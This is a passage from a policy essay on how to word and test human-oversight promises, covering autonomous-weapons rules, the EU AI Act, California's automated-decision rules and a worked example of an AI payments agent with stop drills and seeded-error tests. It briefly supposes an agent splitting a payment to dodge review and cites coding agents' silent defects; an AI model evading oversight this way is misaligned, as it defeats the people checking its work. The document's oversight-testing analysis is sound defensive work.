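That standard is demanding if a company takes it seriously. Data & Society's *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026), based on fieldwork in a computational biology laboratory, breaks effective oversight into four parts. People need to know what the system can and cannot do, see enough of what it does, have meaningful control over it, and be able to intervene in time. A developer can measure most of this. It could publish how much of its agents' work people or automated systems monitor, as the *Evaluating Offline Monitoring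 of Internal AI Agents* study recommends, and how long it takes to stop an agent. If a developer drops individual approvals without publishing such figures, users have to assume that something better has replaced them.

The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic have recently discussed a promise that would tie the pace of development to oversight. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) describes a proposal by OpenAI's Jakub Pachocki. Developers would adopt common limits on capability, and each would commit not to cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone. The limits would be based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, welcomes the idea but warns that pretraining loss has drawbacks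 as the basis for a limit. It leaves out reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to solve problems and write code.

Such a promise would answer the competition argument, because the same limits would bind every developer that joined. It would also reverse the usual order, in which companies build a model and then work out how to supervise it. But the developers would have to define the milestone as precisely as the limit. If the milestone were only "adequate monitoring," each company could decide for itself when it had met it. Outsiders could check a milestone that required a set share of planted attacks to reach a human reviewer in time to be stopped.

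## How other rules define human involvement

Some rules require human involvement to have a certain quality, such as being "meaningful". Others list what a person must know, do or be able to stop. The difference matters to an inspector, who can examine a system, its records and its staff but has no authority to decide what the rule should mean. The inspector can press a required stop button to see whether it works, but can only offer an opinion on whether human control is meaningful. Armed forces have mostly chosen to name a quality, while regulators in Brussels and California have listed more specific requirements.

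### NATO and British wording

NATO's 2021 AI strategy commits the alliance to developing and using AI with "appropriate levels of judgment and care". The wording closely follows the Pentagon's ethical principles for AI, and an inspector would have trouble checking compliance with it. The strategy's principle of "governability" is more useful because it requires that people be able to disengage or deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. An inspector could ask a crew to switch off a drone's targeting and watch whether it stops. But the principle sets no time limit, so a shutdown that takes ten minutes might pass.

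Britain's Ministry of Defence went a little further in its 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. The policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets, and calls weapons without it unacceptable. A person can be involved by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits beforehand. This is clearer than the American directive, but it accepts advance authorization as readily as live review. A commander who sends a munition to find and attack tanks across a province for a week has set its limits. An inspector could confirm that someone set them, but the policy gives no basis for objecting that they were too wide.

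The British government also says it does not intend to develop "fully autonomous weapon systems". It has declined to officially define an autonomous weapon, so outsiders can't tell which weapons would break that promise.

### Meaningful human control

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns on weapons, popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Campaigners and many states now prefer it to the American standard, and they usually want more human involvement in each attack than the directive requires. Article 36 later said such control needs predictable technology, accurate information for the user, a timely chance to judge and intervene, and someone to hold accountable. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026), from the main campaign coalition, calls users' functional understanding of a weapon "a key component". An inspector could test that understanding by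 asking operators what the weapon will attack, what it might mistake for a target and when it will stop. But this test comes from the campaigners' explanations, so a treaty that contained only the phrase "meaningful human control" would not include it.

The United States objects that governments interpret "meaningful human control" differently, so agreeing on the phrase might only hide their disagreement. That objection is fair, but it applies equally to the American standard of "appropriate" human judgment. American officials also prefer "judgment" to "control" because an operator in full control may still approve strikes by reflex. Campaigners can reply that such control isn't meaningful. "Meaningful" also implies at least some control, whereas a department could decide that the appropriate level of judgment over a particular shot is none, though an inspector couldn't tell from either word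 how much is required.

### What the United Nations experts agreed

Governments have argued over this wording for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a treaty whose 128 member states decide by consensus. A group of government experts held 30 days of formal meetings on autonomous weapons between 2024 and 2026 and adopted a report on 4 September. The group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, called the result "monumental" at a preparatory meeting, according to the United Nations' automatic transcript, *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*.

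The experts changed their phrase for human involvement several times. Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems* describes a November 2024 draft that would have prohibited the use of weapons operating without "context-appropriate human control and judgement". The CCW GGE on LAWS's December 2025 draft, *Rolling Text*, kept "context-appropriate" but put judgement before control. By the end, delegations were discussing "control and human judgment".

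The new word order matters because "human" no longer clearly modifies "control." Human Rights Watch's *Convention on Conventional Weapons Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), a statement Bonnie Docherty delivered to the group, asked delegations to attach "human" to both nouns. According to a United Nations transcript, Greece also preferred the earlier wording but accepted the change because the text makes clear that humans exercise the control.

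The draft that the experts took into their final week was much more specific than any of these phrases. According to Human Rights Watch, its paragraph 36 included:

- a responsible chain of command that oversees the weapon
- limits on what the weapon may attack, where, for how long, how many times and on what scale
- a guarantee that only a human can alter its targets or its mission
- a way to switch the weapon off or otherwise neutralise it

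An inspector could check most of this. Software logs would show whether anything other than a person had changed the mission. If an order allowed five engagements, flight records would show whether there had been more. But someone still has to set that limit, and a commander could set it at fifty.

It is less clear how much of this detail the final report kept. In den Bosch told the preparatory meeting that the report specifies how people exercise control and judgment. At the same meeting, Austria complained that a few delegations had introduced last-minute changes, some of them fundamental, and that important paragraphs had been removed. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) also found that the report did not fully reflect the group's progress, but described it as a sufficient basis for negotiations.

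Governments also disagree about whether the words on control add anything to existing law. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report* records that the chair moved the phrase from the part on existing humanitarian law to the part on duties specific to autonomous weapons, which suggests that the duty is new. But according to another United Nations transcript, Turkey said just before the report's adoption that references to control and human judgment create no new legal standard and do not require constant, direct human control in every phase of a weapon's use. Russia wants each state to choose its own forms and methods of control, which, combined with Turkey's reading, would leave an inspector almost nothing to check.

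The report's definition of a lethal autonomous weapon system may prove more useful. It covers weapons and components operating together that are "capable of" identifying, selecting and engaging a target, with loss of life, without intervention by a human operator. In den Bosch explained that the definition depends on what a system can do, regardless of its makers' purpose. An inspector can test a capability, but the Pentagon's semi-autonomous category depends on what a weapon is intended to do, which is harder to establish from outside.

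The two approaches agree on groups of targets. In den Bosch said that a "specific group of targets" means one that the people planning or carrying out the attack have determined themselves, such as a particular formation. A system that chooses which objects to attack within a class falls under the definition. A munition sent to find any tank of a given model would therefore count as autonomous under both the Geneva and Washington approaches.

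EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) points out that the definition may also cover more than its drafters wanted. An earlier draft covered only "functionally integrated" components, which excluded, for example, a weather station that sends data to a missile battery able to fire without it. The final text requires only that components operate together. In a network where different sensors and programs find, check and attack a target, any software that can contribute might count as part of the weapon system, including targeting software of the kind the directive appears to exclude. In den Bosch has said that the new phrase means the same as the old one, so its reach is unsettled.

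### The limits the Red Cross wants

Since 2021, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) has called for limits on the targets, duration, area and scale of autonomous attacks, and for keeping autonomous weapons away from where civilians are present. In August, the ICRC supported the experts' draft as a starting point but asked for two additions in its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026). One would ban autonomous weapons that a person's presence, proximity or contact can trigger, or whose target profile otherwise represents people. The other would restrict the remaining weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as missiles, tanks, military radars and warships.

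The phrase "by nature" excludes things that are military only because of their current use, purpose or location. The ICRC gives the example of a civilian bus that carries soldiers and then returns to ordinary service. A weapon that has learned to attack the bus may strike after the soldiers have left. The school in Minab, which had once been part of a military compound, shows how a target's status can change while the information about it does not. The restriction would not have prevented the strike on the school, because people apparently chose the target.

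These additions are the easiest of the military proposals to check. An inspector could read the list of target profiles in the weapon's software and look for anything other than military equipment. They could also send volunteers past the sensors of an unarmed version to see whether it registers them as targets. The limits on duration, area and scale are less definite. The ICRC does not propose a maximum number of hours or square kilometres, so an inspector could check these limits only after someone wrote the numbers into an order.

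The ICRC argues that it is hard to imagine realistic combat in which autonomous weapons could attack people without a significant risk of breaking the law. Wounded, sick or surrendering soldiers are at risk as well as civilians. The ICRC also fears that police forces, armed groups and criminals would acquire the weapons. Russia, speaking of autonomous weapons in general, replied at the preparatory meeting that they have big advantages for humanitarian law and that it sees no convincing case for new restrictions. Although a precise weapon may well do less damage than artillery, the case for a special rule on people is strong, because recognising that a man with a rifle is trying to surrender is much harder than recognising a tank.

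Several earlier UN drafts contained the restriction to military objectives by nature, which was one of the experts' easiest limits to check. The experts removed it before their final week began, and the ICRC objected.

### What the November meeting decided

The treaty's member states took up the experts' report at a review conference in Geneva in November 2026. *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes* (Løvold, 2026) reports that 163 countries voted for a UN resolution on the subject on 29 October. Seven countries had proposed 25 days of negotiations and a draft protocol in 2027. Ambassador Elmer Schialer of Peru, who was to chair the relevant committee, suggested a slower timetable of 15 days in each of the next two years and a draft by 2028.

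Ziegler (2026) reports in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* that diplomats at the conference reached only a minimal consensus and could not agree on a specific mandate to negotiate a legally binding ban. Governments including Russia and the United States had opposed new binding rules, arguing that existing law is enough.

The outcome leaves open whether any future rules will bind governments or protect people from being targeted. *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026), published on the ICRC's law and policy blog on 3 December, calls for a ban on anti-personnel autonomous weapons. Because the forum works by consensus, any member can block such a ban there, however many countries support it elsewhere. In the 1990s, governments that wanted to ban anti-personnel mines left this forum and wrote their own treaty, which the United States has never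 joined.

### The fiscal 2027 defense bill

The Senate Armed Services Committee's draft of the fiscal 2027 defense bill keeps the directive's phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" but changes the verb. The directive requires weapons to *allow* people to exercise that judgment, while the Senate text, as quoted by Arms Control Today, would require the department to "ensure personnel exercise" it. A well-designed weapon could therefore satisfy the directive's sentence on design even if its crew never thought about the target, but it would not meet the Senate's requirement.

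The draft also adds several particulars.

| Senate addition | What an inspector could check | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Systems must allow supervision by human operators | Whether a working display and data link exist | Whether anyone must be watching |
| Methods for intervention or termination | Whether an attack stops on command | How quickly it must stop |
| Fail-safe mechanisms for manual control | Whether a crew can take over after a fault | How well the crew must then perform |
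| Adequate monitoring data for controllers | What reaches the screen, and how late | What counts as adequate |
| Records of target selection data and logic | Whether each attack has a record | Who may read it |
| A repository of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses | Whether known incidents appear in it | How to find incidents nobody reported |

The targeting records would probably help most. Investigators could use them to find out whether a weapon attacked because of its sensor reading, an old database entry or an operator's choice. The repository could reveal a recurring problem before it kills anyone, as reports of near misses do in aviation. But the requirement to obey international law, the rules of engagement and department policy only restates existing duties. So does "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force", unless another part of the bill specifies what the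 responsible person must do.

The draft would write the existing review process into law and assign testing to the Pentagon's operational test office. Checking compliance would require inspectors, but Arms Control Today reports that this year's budget request would cut the office's funding by two-thirds.

The Senate text would prohibit using autonomy or AI for any decision to launch or detonate a nuclear weapon. An inspector applying this rule would not have to decide what is appropriate, but would still have to work out where a decision begins. The text does not include Senator Kirsten Gillibrand's proposed ban on using AI to choose nuclear targets.

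The House text requires the Pentagon to update its policy and consider many of the same subjects, but lets the department decide more of the content. An inspector could check that an update exists and mentions each subject, but the department could consider operator supervision, for instance, and still decide not to require it.

Neither version appears to have become law by early December 2026. The House committee approved its bill in early June, and Roll Call expected the full House to consider it before the July recess (*Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*, 2026). Field (2026), in *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, compares the mid-July versions of the two bills and finds the Senate more willing to impose reporting requirements and travel restrictions on officials. In November, the Senate Appropriations Committee's spending summary, *Defense, 2027*,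 still referred to the authorization act by its Senate bill number, S. 4784. Congress finished the previous three defense acts in December, so negotiators may soon settle on the Senate's list, the House's instruction or something in between.

Congress has already enacted a precise reporting duty for waivers of Directive 3000.09 and any successor, which AGORA's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* reproduces. Within 30 days of a waiver, the defense secretary must send the defense committees a written notice with the reasons, a description of the weapon and the waiver's expected duration. The committees could easily spot a late or incomplete notice. However, the rule covers only waivers "under" the directive, so the department might argue that it does not apply if the Barrier Removal Board uses its separate power to waive requirements.

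### Article 14 of the EU's AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not apply to systems used solely for military, defence or national security purposes, but its Article 14 begins much like the Pentagon's key sentence. Developers must design high-risk AI systems so that people can effectively oversee them during use. These include many systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a place at a university. As in the directive, this duty to make oversight possible does not by itself require anyone to examine a particular decision.

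Article 14 then goes further, by listing what the people in charge of oversight must be able to do:

- understand the system's capacities and limits, and monitor it for faults
- remain aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or to disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene, or stop it safely with a button or similar procedure

The last two abilities are the easiest to check. If a bank's software rejects a loan application, an inspector can ask an employee to reverse the rejection and see whether the software allows it. To check understanding and interpretation, the inspector has to test the employee, perhaps with cases whose answers are known. Awareness of automation bias is the weakest requirement, because a bank could show that everyone took a course on it without showing that anyone made fewer mistakes afterwards.

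All five abilities apply only "as appropriate and proportionate", which restores some of the discretion the list removed. A separate article requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. The two articles cover both the machine and the person, but neither sets a minimum review time.

A stricter rule applies to remote biometric identification, which identifies people at a distance, for instance by comparing faces from a camera with a database. Nobody may act on a match unless at least two competent, trained and authorised people have separately verified and confirmed it. The system's logs must identify those people, so an inspector can check for two names whenever a match led to action.

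The word "separately" matters because a second review catches more errors when it is independent of the first. Suppose each reviewer wrongly confirms 10% of false matches. If their mistakes are unrelated, both will confirm only 1% of them. If the second reviewer follows the first, the figure stays at 10%, even though the log contains two names. An inspector who finds confirmations three seconds apart would have good reason to ask whether the second reviewer checked the match independently.

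The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law treats requiring two reviewers as disproportionate. These are among the uses where a false match can do the most harm.

Article 14 also does not yet apply. It was due to apply from August 2026, but changes to the AI Act that year postponed it to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. Until then, a company that says it "meets Article 14" is describing how it has prepared for a future duty.

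### California's test of human involvement

California's privacy regulator has rules on automated decisions that define what a person must do before a business can claim that a person took part. The rules do not require human involvement. Businesses already using such technology must follow them from 1 January 2027.

The rules cover significant decisions about lending, housing, education, employment and health care. If software replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, the business must notify the people affected, explain the technology on request and, with some exceptions, let them opt out. A business avoids these duties if its process has "human involvement", which requires a reviewer to:

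1. know how to interpret and use the software's output to make the decision
2. review and analyse that output and any other information relevant to the decision
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis

A landlord might use software to score would-be tenants. If an employee rejects everyone who scores below 600 without opening their files, a person has rejected each applicant, but this does not qualify as human involvement under the rules because the employee did not look at the other relevant information. If only the head office can overturn a score, even an employee who reads every file fails the last requirement.

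An inspector could ask the employee to explain a score, check the computer's permissions and see which files the employee opened. The inspector could also check the employee's workload. An employee who decided 960 applications in an eight-hour day had 30 seconds for each, which is probably too little time to analyse all the relevant information. If the employee agreed with the software in every case, the inspector would have reason to look more closely, but this would not prove a breach, since the scores might have been right.

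Businesses have an incentive to stretch the definition because it offers them a way out of other duties. A landlord might have employees open each file briefly so that the computer records that it was opened. The regulator still gains something, because the landlord must now make a specific claim that could turn out to be false, rather than just say that "a human makes the final decision."

California's definition of human involvement, though not written for warfare, is a useful comparison for the official assurance that a human made the final decision to strike in Minab. If the United Nations mission is right that American forces did not adequately verify their intelligence, a person with full authority made the decision without properly analysing the other relevant information. Under California's rules, that would not count as human involvement in a decision about renting a flat.

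### Which words an inspector can use

One can test whether an added word changes a duty by describing an arrangement that complied without the word but fails with it, then naming the evidence that would show the failure. If an order lists military radars as the only permitted target, an attack on a lorry breaches it, and the flight record will show the breach. If a rule changes "human control" to "meaningful human control", two inspectors with the same evidence may still disagree about all but the most extreme cases.

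The words "appropriate", "context-appropriate", "effective" and "adequate" mostly fail this test because they leave the important choice to whoever applies the rule, though they can be useful in a rule that must cover many situations. References to responsibility and to existing law usually fail too, because a commander is responsible and the law applies whether or not the rule mentions either.

The words that pass tend to be plain. "Two" people and "30 days" can be counted. The rule that "only a human" may change the mission reserves for people an act that software could otherwise perform. "Separately" rules out a second reviewer who copies the first, and "authority to change the decision" rules out a clerk who can only pass it on. A duty to keep records helps with all of these, because most breaches would otherwise leave no trace.

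A rule's verbs matter as much as its adjectives. "Allow", "enable" and "be able to" describe the equipment, so an inspector can check compliance before anyone uses the equipment. "Exercise", "review" and "verify" describe what a person does, so evidence of compliance has to come from real use. A rule needs both kinds of verb, because stopping a system takes both a stop button and someone to press it.

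The California rules and Article 14 use words such as "understand", "know" and "interpret", but set no examination or pass mark for checking whether a reviewer can do these things. They also do not specify how many of a system's mistakes a reviewer must catch, so a bank or landlord could satisfy every item on the list with reviewers who miss most of the mistakes.

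## How to write and run a test of an oversight promise

A company or an army can test its reviewers to find out how many mistakes they miss, and it can word its promise so that a bad result counts as a breach. The Department of Defense already has a similar policy. Its *DoD Directive 3000.09* (2023) requires officials to formulate "concrete, testable requirements" for autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons. A requirement is testable if two people who watch the same trial will normally agree on whether the weapon and its crew passed.

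### What the Pentagon has published

The under secretary for research and engineering oversees these requirements for all "non-AI elements" of the weapons. The same official works with the department's chief digital and AI officer on requirements for putting its AI principles into practice. Although neither duty explicitly includes the human judgment standard, an operator's screen and stop control are arguably non-AI elements, and one of the AI principles commits personnel to "appropriate levels of judgment and care". To carry out the order in full, officials would have to turn that phrase into a requirement that testers could check.

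The most useful response so far is *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), which covers the testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems under operational conditions. Testers must evaluate how well users can predict what a system will do, including outside the conditions it was built for, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react to it. The manual sets no pass mark for either ability, so it is unclear whether a crew that noticed half of the faults would pass. It also excludes generative AI, including today's frontier models, until test procedures mature.

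The Department of Defense followed with two guidebooks in 2025. *DT&E of AI-Enabled Systems* calls for tests of how people and machines work together and of "calibrated trust", which means trusting a system about as much as its performance deserves. *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* describes the difficulties more openly. It says that requirements for autonomous behaviour are often "subjective, untestable, or poorly defined", and that the AI principles have "no clear and established standards" for testing, more than two and a half years after the directive ordered officials to write those standards. The guidebook also leaves out decision aids that do not act physically, so it is of little use for targeting software.

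One of its examples is a robot arm that has to pick up a tool without hitting anything else. Engineers may write rules so detailed that they conflict, such as "the arm shall not contact objects" and "the arm shall grasp the tool", or they may delete everything that looks untestable and keep only a general aim, which gives the designer too little to work with. Most oversight promises are too general in this way. A company that tries to fix this by writing forty pages of approval rules may well end up with rules that conflict.

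### Eight things to write down

A drafter can avoid both faults by settling eight points in order.

1. Name the action covered. Describe it by features that software can recognise, such as the size of a payment or the deletion of a file. "High-impact" is not such a feature, because somebody has to judge the impact before the rule can apply.
2. Name the person responsible, by role and training, and name a stand-in. A promise that depends on one particular person lapses when that person goes on holiday.
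3. List the information that person sees. It has to include whatever would reveal the mistakes the promise is meant to prevent.
4. Set the deadline, both the latest moment for a decision and the shortest time the reviewer must have to reach it.
5. Describe the power to stop. Specify what the person can halt, how fast the halt takes effect, and whether anyone can overrule it.
6. Specify what the system does if nobody answers. For a payment, silence can safely mean no. For a ship's gun facing a missile, it may have to mean yes, and the drafter should write that down where others can object to it.
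7. Describe the record, including who keeps it and who may read it.
8. Define the result that counts as a breach, and what the organisation must then do.

The order matters because each answer limits the later ones. The list of actions determines how many decisions reviewers must make, and the information determines how long each decision takes. If the reviewers need more time than the deadline allows, the drafter must shorten the list, hire more reviewers or change what happens when nobody answers.

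Points two and five belong together. In *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment on people who oversaw a drone that crashed, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one and saw a weaker causal link between themselves and the crash. A promise that makes someone responsible for an action they cannot stop is unfair to them and probably makes them less attentive.

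### Rewriting a promise about payments

Suppose a company's AI agent pays its suppliers, and the company promises its customers and auditors the following:

> Humans oversee high-impact actions.

The company could keep this promise by having a manager glance at the monthly total. The table shows a replacement promise. Its thresholds are illustrative, and a real company would have to choose its own.

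| Point | New wording | Illustrative threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Action | The agent holds any payment that exceeds the limit, goes to a new account, or goes to an account whose details changed recently. All payments to one supplier within the counting period count as one payment. | Limit of $5,000; change within 30 days; counting period of 7 days |
| Person | A trained approver who did not request the purchase decides. A deputy with the same training takes over during absences. | Training every 12 months |
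| Information | The approver sees the invoice, the purchase order, the bank details on file, and the date and source of any change to them. | None |
| Deadline | The approver decides within the review period and handles no more than the daily maximum. | 4 working hours; 90 payments a day |
| Power to stop | The approver can refuse a payment or freeze the agent. Once a freeze takes effect, the agent can send nothing. | Freeze takes effect within 60 seconds |
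| No answer | The payment stays unsent and the duty manager receives an alert. The agent may not resubmit or reroute it. | Alert after 4 working hours |
| Record | A log that the agent cannot edit shows what the approver opened, when, what they decided and any reason they gave. | Kept for 2 years |
| Breach | A covered payment leaves without approval, a stop drill ends too late, or a quarterly test fails to show that approvers miss few enough errors. The company reports any breach to its auditor. | Drill limit of 15 minutes; miss rate below 5% with 95% confidence; report within 10 working days |

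The new wording is much longer than the old, but most of it addresses a specific way the promise could fail. Without the counting period, an agent could avoid review by splitting a $9,000 invoice into two payments of $4,500. The wording includes the date and source of any change to the bank details because a common fraud begins with a forged email asking a company to update a supplier's account, and an approver can't detect that from the invoice alone.

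The company also has to be able to afford enough approvers to keep the promise. If the agent holds 200 payments a day, each takes four minutes to review, and an approver spends six hours a day on reviews, each approver can complete 90 and the company needs three. Holding payments also means that an honest but unusual one may reach the supplier a day late.

Fixed numbers go out of date. A $5,000 limit that is sensible this year may make no sense once the agent takes over the company's property leases. That is a reason to keep the numbers in a separate dated schedule, as in the right-hand column, so that the company can change them without reopening the promise. Each old number should stay in force until the company publishes a new one and explains the change. The White House order for a yearly review of the weapons directive follows a similar idea, but yearly review is too infrequent for a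 system that changes every few months. The company should also review the schedule whenever it adopts a new model, even if the model seems no better or worse than the last. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) describes two systems whose accuracy when working alone differed by only 0.3 percentage points. For each to reach a reliability target of 76%, people had to review 39.2% of one system's work and 29.6% of the other's.

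### Timing a stop drill

The agent in the example sends small payments to familiar accounts without asking anyone. If it starts sending wrong payments, the company's only protection under the promise is that somebody notices and freezes the agent. A stop drill measures how long that takes.

The tester sets off a harmless fault without telling the staff when it will happen. For example, the agent might repeatedly pay the same small invoice to an account the company owns. The tester measures the time from the first wrong payment until the last one is back under the company's control, which may be some time after an approver presses the button. The tester also records when somebody noticed the fault, understood it and decided to act, because each delay has a different remedy. A louder alarm helps people notice the fault, but it doesn't help a team that spends ten minutes looking for the person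 allowed to press the button.

Suppose the time to harm is 15 minutes, because the bank can recall a payment for that long, and the company runs twelve drills. The stops take 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8, 9, 10, 17 and 22 minutes. In two of the drills, the first wrong payments would have been unrecoverable, even though the average stop took just under nine minutes. The tester should compare the slow cases with the time to harm and then find out what they had in common. For example, both may have happened at lunch, when one approver was covering for three.

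For the same reason, the drill has to take place under normal load. If a manager clears the queue first or warns the team to stay at their desks, the drill won't show how the team performs on an ordinary day. The Department of Defense guidebook recommends measures that take account of stress, workload and fatigue, so some drills should fall at the end of a shift or on the last day of the month.

Twelve drills are too few to prove much, even if every stop is in time. They would show with 95% confidence only that fewer than about 22% of stops are late. Getting that figure below 10% would take 29 drills without a late stop. A company that runs a drill every two weeks would need a little over a year to complete them.

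Drills also reveal controls that do not work. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues, 2024) calls controls that only seem to give a person influence "pseudo-options", and includes broken stop buttons as an example. An inspector with a checklist would confirm that the button exists but miss that it is broken. People can also use a working control to stop the wrong thing. Knight Capital's staff removed the good software from seven servers and made their losses worse, so at least some drills should use a fault whose cause is not obvious.

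A similar drill would put a number on one of the vaguer parts of the weapons directive. The Department of Defense defines a supervised autonomous weapon as one whose operator can end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". A Phalanx gun fires up to 75 rounds a second, so if two seconds pass between the order to hold fire and the last shot, it fires up to 150 more rounds. Whether that is acceptable depends on what lies behind the target. Testers can measure the delay at sea against target drones, or in a simulator for weapons that are too dangerous to misdirect on purpose.

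### Planting errors and counting misses

Testers can place known mistakes, called seeded errors, among real cases to find out whether the approvers would catch a single bad payment among the 200 they see each day. Stop drills do not show this.

Airport security has run tests like this for decades. Software in many X-ray machines occasionally adds an image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real passenger's bag. The screener then sees a message that the threat was fictional, whether or not they flagged the bag, and the machine records a miss if they let it through. Airports thus learn how well screeners perform on an ordinary working day with real luggage, which a classroom exam would not show.

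For the payments agent, someone outside the approval team should write the errors, preferably by adapting real mistakes made by the company or its competitors. One invoice might carry a new account number from a forged email, and another might be a duplicate with a slightly different reference. The writer could also borrow errors from the experiment on financial statements in *Counting the Bandages* (2026), such as a figure from the wrong period, a figure from another company or two swapped digits. The payment system must block every seeded payment that an approver releases, so that no money is lost. The approver should learn of the miss soon afterwards, because people get better at finding a system's errors after seeing them in training.

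#### How many errors to plant

If approvers miss 5% of errors, the chance that they catch 59 in a row is 0.95^59, or about 4.8%. So if they catch all 59 errors in a test, the company can claim with 95% confidence that they miss fewer than 5% of errors like these. A test with 58 errors is slightly too small, because the chance of catching them all would be 5.1%. If approvers miss one error, the same claim requires a test with 93.

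| Misses | Seeded errors needed to support a miss rate below 5% | Chance that approvers who truly miss 2% pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 59 | 30% |
| 1 | 93 | 44% |
| 2 | 124 | 55% |
| 4 | 181 | 70% |

The right-hand column shows that a small test can fail good approvers. Approvers who miss only 2% of errors are well within the promise, but they would fail the 59-error test seven times out of ten. A company that believes its team is good therefore has a reason to pay for the larger test.

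The company must also choose the number of errors to plant before the test starts. If it plants 59, sees one miss, and then plants another 34 to reach 93, it gives a weak team two chances to pass. A team that truly misses 5% of errors would then pass about 7.5% of the time, so the real confidence is closer to 92% than 95%.

These figures describe the team as a whole. If two approvers catch everything and a third misses one error in seven, the team's average miss rate is just under 5%, but a seventh of the bad payments that reach the third approver will go out. Splitting 93 errors among three people gives each person 31. Someone who catches all 31 probably misses fewer than 10% of errors in general, and showing that each person misses fewer than 5% would take 59 errors each.

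Few of the reviewers in recent experiments would come close to the illustrative 5%. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking an AI system's ratings of teaching videos caught 44% of planted errors, ranging from 29% of the smallest to 55% of the largest. People who oversaw a coding agent fixed 39% of its silent defects. Comparing two account numbers is easier than either task, so approvers may do much better, but a company shouldn't assume they will. A short test can reveal a poor miss rate, because a team that misses half of all errors has only about one chance in a thousand of catching all of the first ten.

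If the team fails the test, the company could have software compare the account numbers, or hold fewer payments so that reviewers have more time for each. It could also publish a weaker figure. Customers can plan around a measured miss rate, even one of 30%, more easily than around an untested assurance.

#### Counting false alarms as well

An approver could pass any of these tests by refusing every payment. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose analysing oversight with signal detection theory, which researchers first developed for radar operators trying to tell aircraft from noise. The theory separates sensitivity, the ability to tell bad cases from good ones, from response bias, the general readiness to raise an alarm. A common measure of sensitivity is:

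**d′ = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)**

Here z converts a percentage into a number of standard deviations on a bell curve, and a d′ of zero means the person is guessing. An approver who refuses 90% of bad payments and 5% of good ones has a d′ of 1.28 + 1.64, or about 2.9. One who refuses 95% of bad payments and 10% of good ones has the same score. The second approver is more suspicious but no better at telling bad payments from good ones, and refuses about 20 of 200 good payments a day instead of 10. The EduPanel experts, with 44% detection and 10% false alarms, score about 1.1.

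The distinction helps a manager choose a remedy. A stern email can quickly make approvers more suspicious, but they need better information, more practice or more time to become more discerning. The quarterly test should therefore also set a maximum false-alarm rate (for example, 5%), and the company should report both rates together.

The test should also check whether people act on the errors they notice. Langer and colleagues treat effective oversight as reliable detection together with effective intervention, and a person can detect an error without intervening. The experts in *EduPanel* often gave a planted error a low score for agreement but rarely changed their own ratings as a result. For payments, an error should count as caught only if the approver refuses or escalates the payment, and as missed if the approver expresses doubt but the payment still goes through.

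#### When reviewers learn to spot the tests

Reviewers talk to each other, and a clumsy seeded error is easy to recognise. If every fake invoice arrives at ten in the morning from an unknown supplier, the approvers will catch them all and the company will learn nothing about how well they catch real errors. Afterwards, the tester can show approvers a mixture of seeded and genuine errors and ask which are which. If they do much better than chance, the result is worthless and the tester needs better fakes. The Department of Defense manual has a similar safeguard for AI models, in which testers withhold an independent set of test data from the developers and add to it over time.

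Planting too many errors distorts the result in another way, because people find things more easily when they expect them. In a 2005 experiment by the psychologist Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues, volunteers searched for tools in images resembling X-rayed baggage. They missed 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and 30% when only one image in a hundred did. AI reviewers can behave similarly. The model in *Counting the Bandages* checked more figures when the experimenters truthfully told it that errors were more common. Seeding 93 errors among 13,000 held payments gives a rate of 0.7%, or between one and two errors per working day in a 65-day quarter. That is probably low enough, unless genuine errors are much rarer.

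It helps if approvers know that any payment may be a test, because they then have a reason to look at every one. This benefit lasts only as long as the tests continue, so a company that tests its team for one quarter and then stops should not keep quoting the result.

Seeded errors also leave gaps that only a broader exercise can find. In 2015 ABC News reported that undercover American inspectors had carried mock explosives or banned weapons through airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts. The inspectors were testing the scanners, the searches and the staff together, whereas planted images test only whether a screener can read a picture. In a similar test for the payments agent, a caller would pretend to be a supplier and ask the accounts department to change the supplier's bank account details. If the clerk enters the new number as verified, every later approver will see matching details.

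### Checking workload and overrides

Between tests, reviewers can use the log to check whether the promise is still plausible. The easiest check is to count the payments each approver handles and measure how long each payment stays open. If an approver released 90 payments in one morning, somebody should ask how the approver reviewed them.

Time and effort are weaker evidence of careful review than they seem. Dissanayake and colleagues found that people who missed defects in a coding agent's work still ran tests and inspected outputs, but never produced the one piece of evidence that would have exposed the defect. The payment log should therefore record whether the approver opened the history of the supplier's bank details, where evidence of a forged email would be, and not just how long they spent on the invoice.

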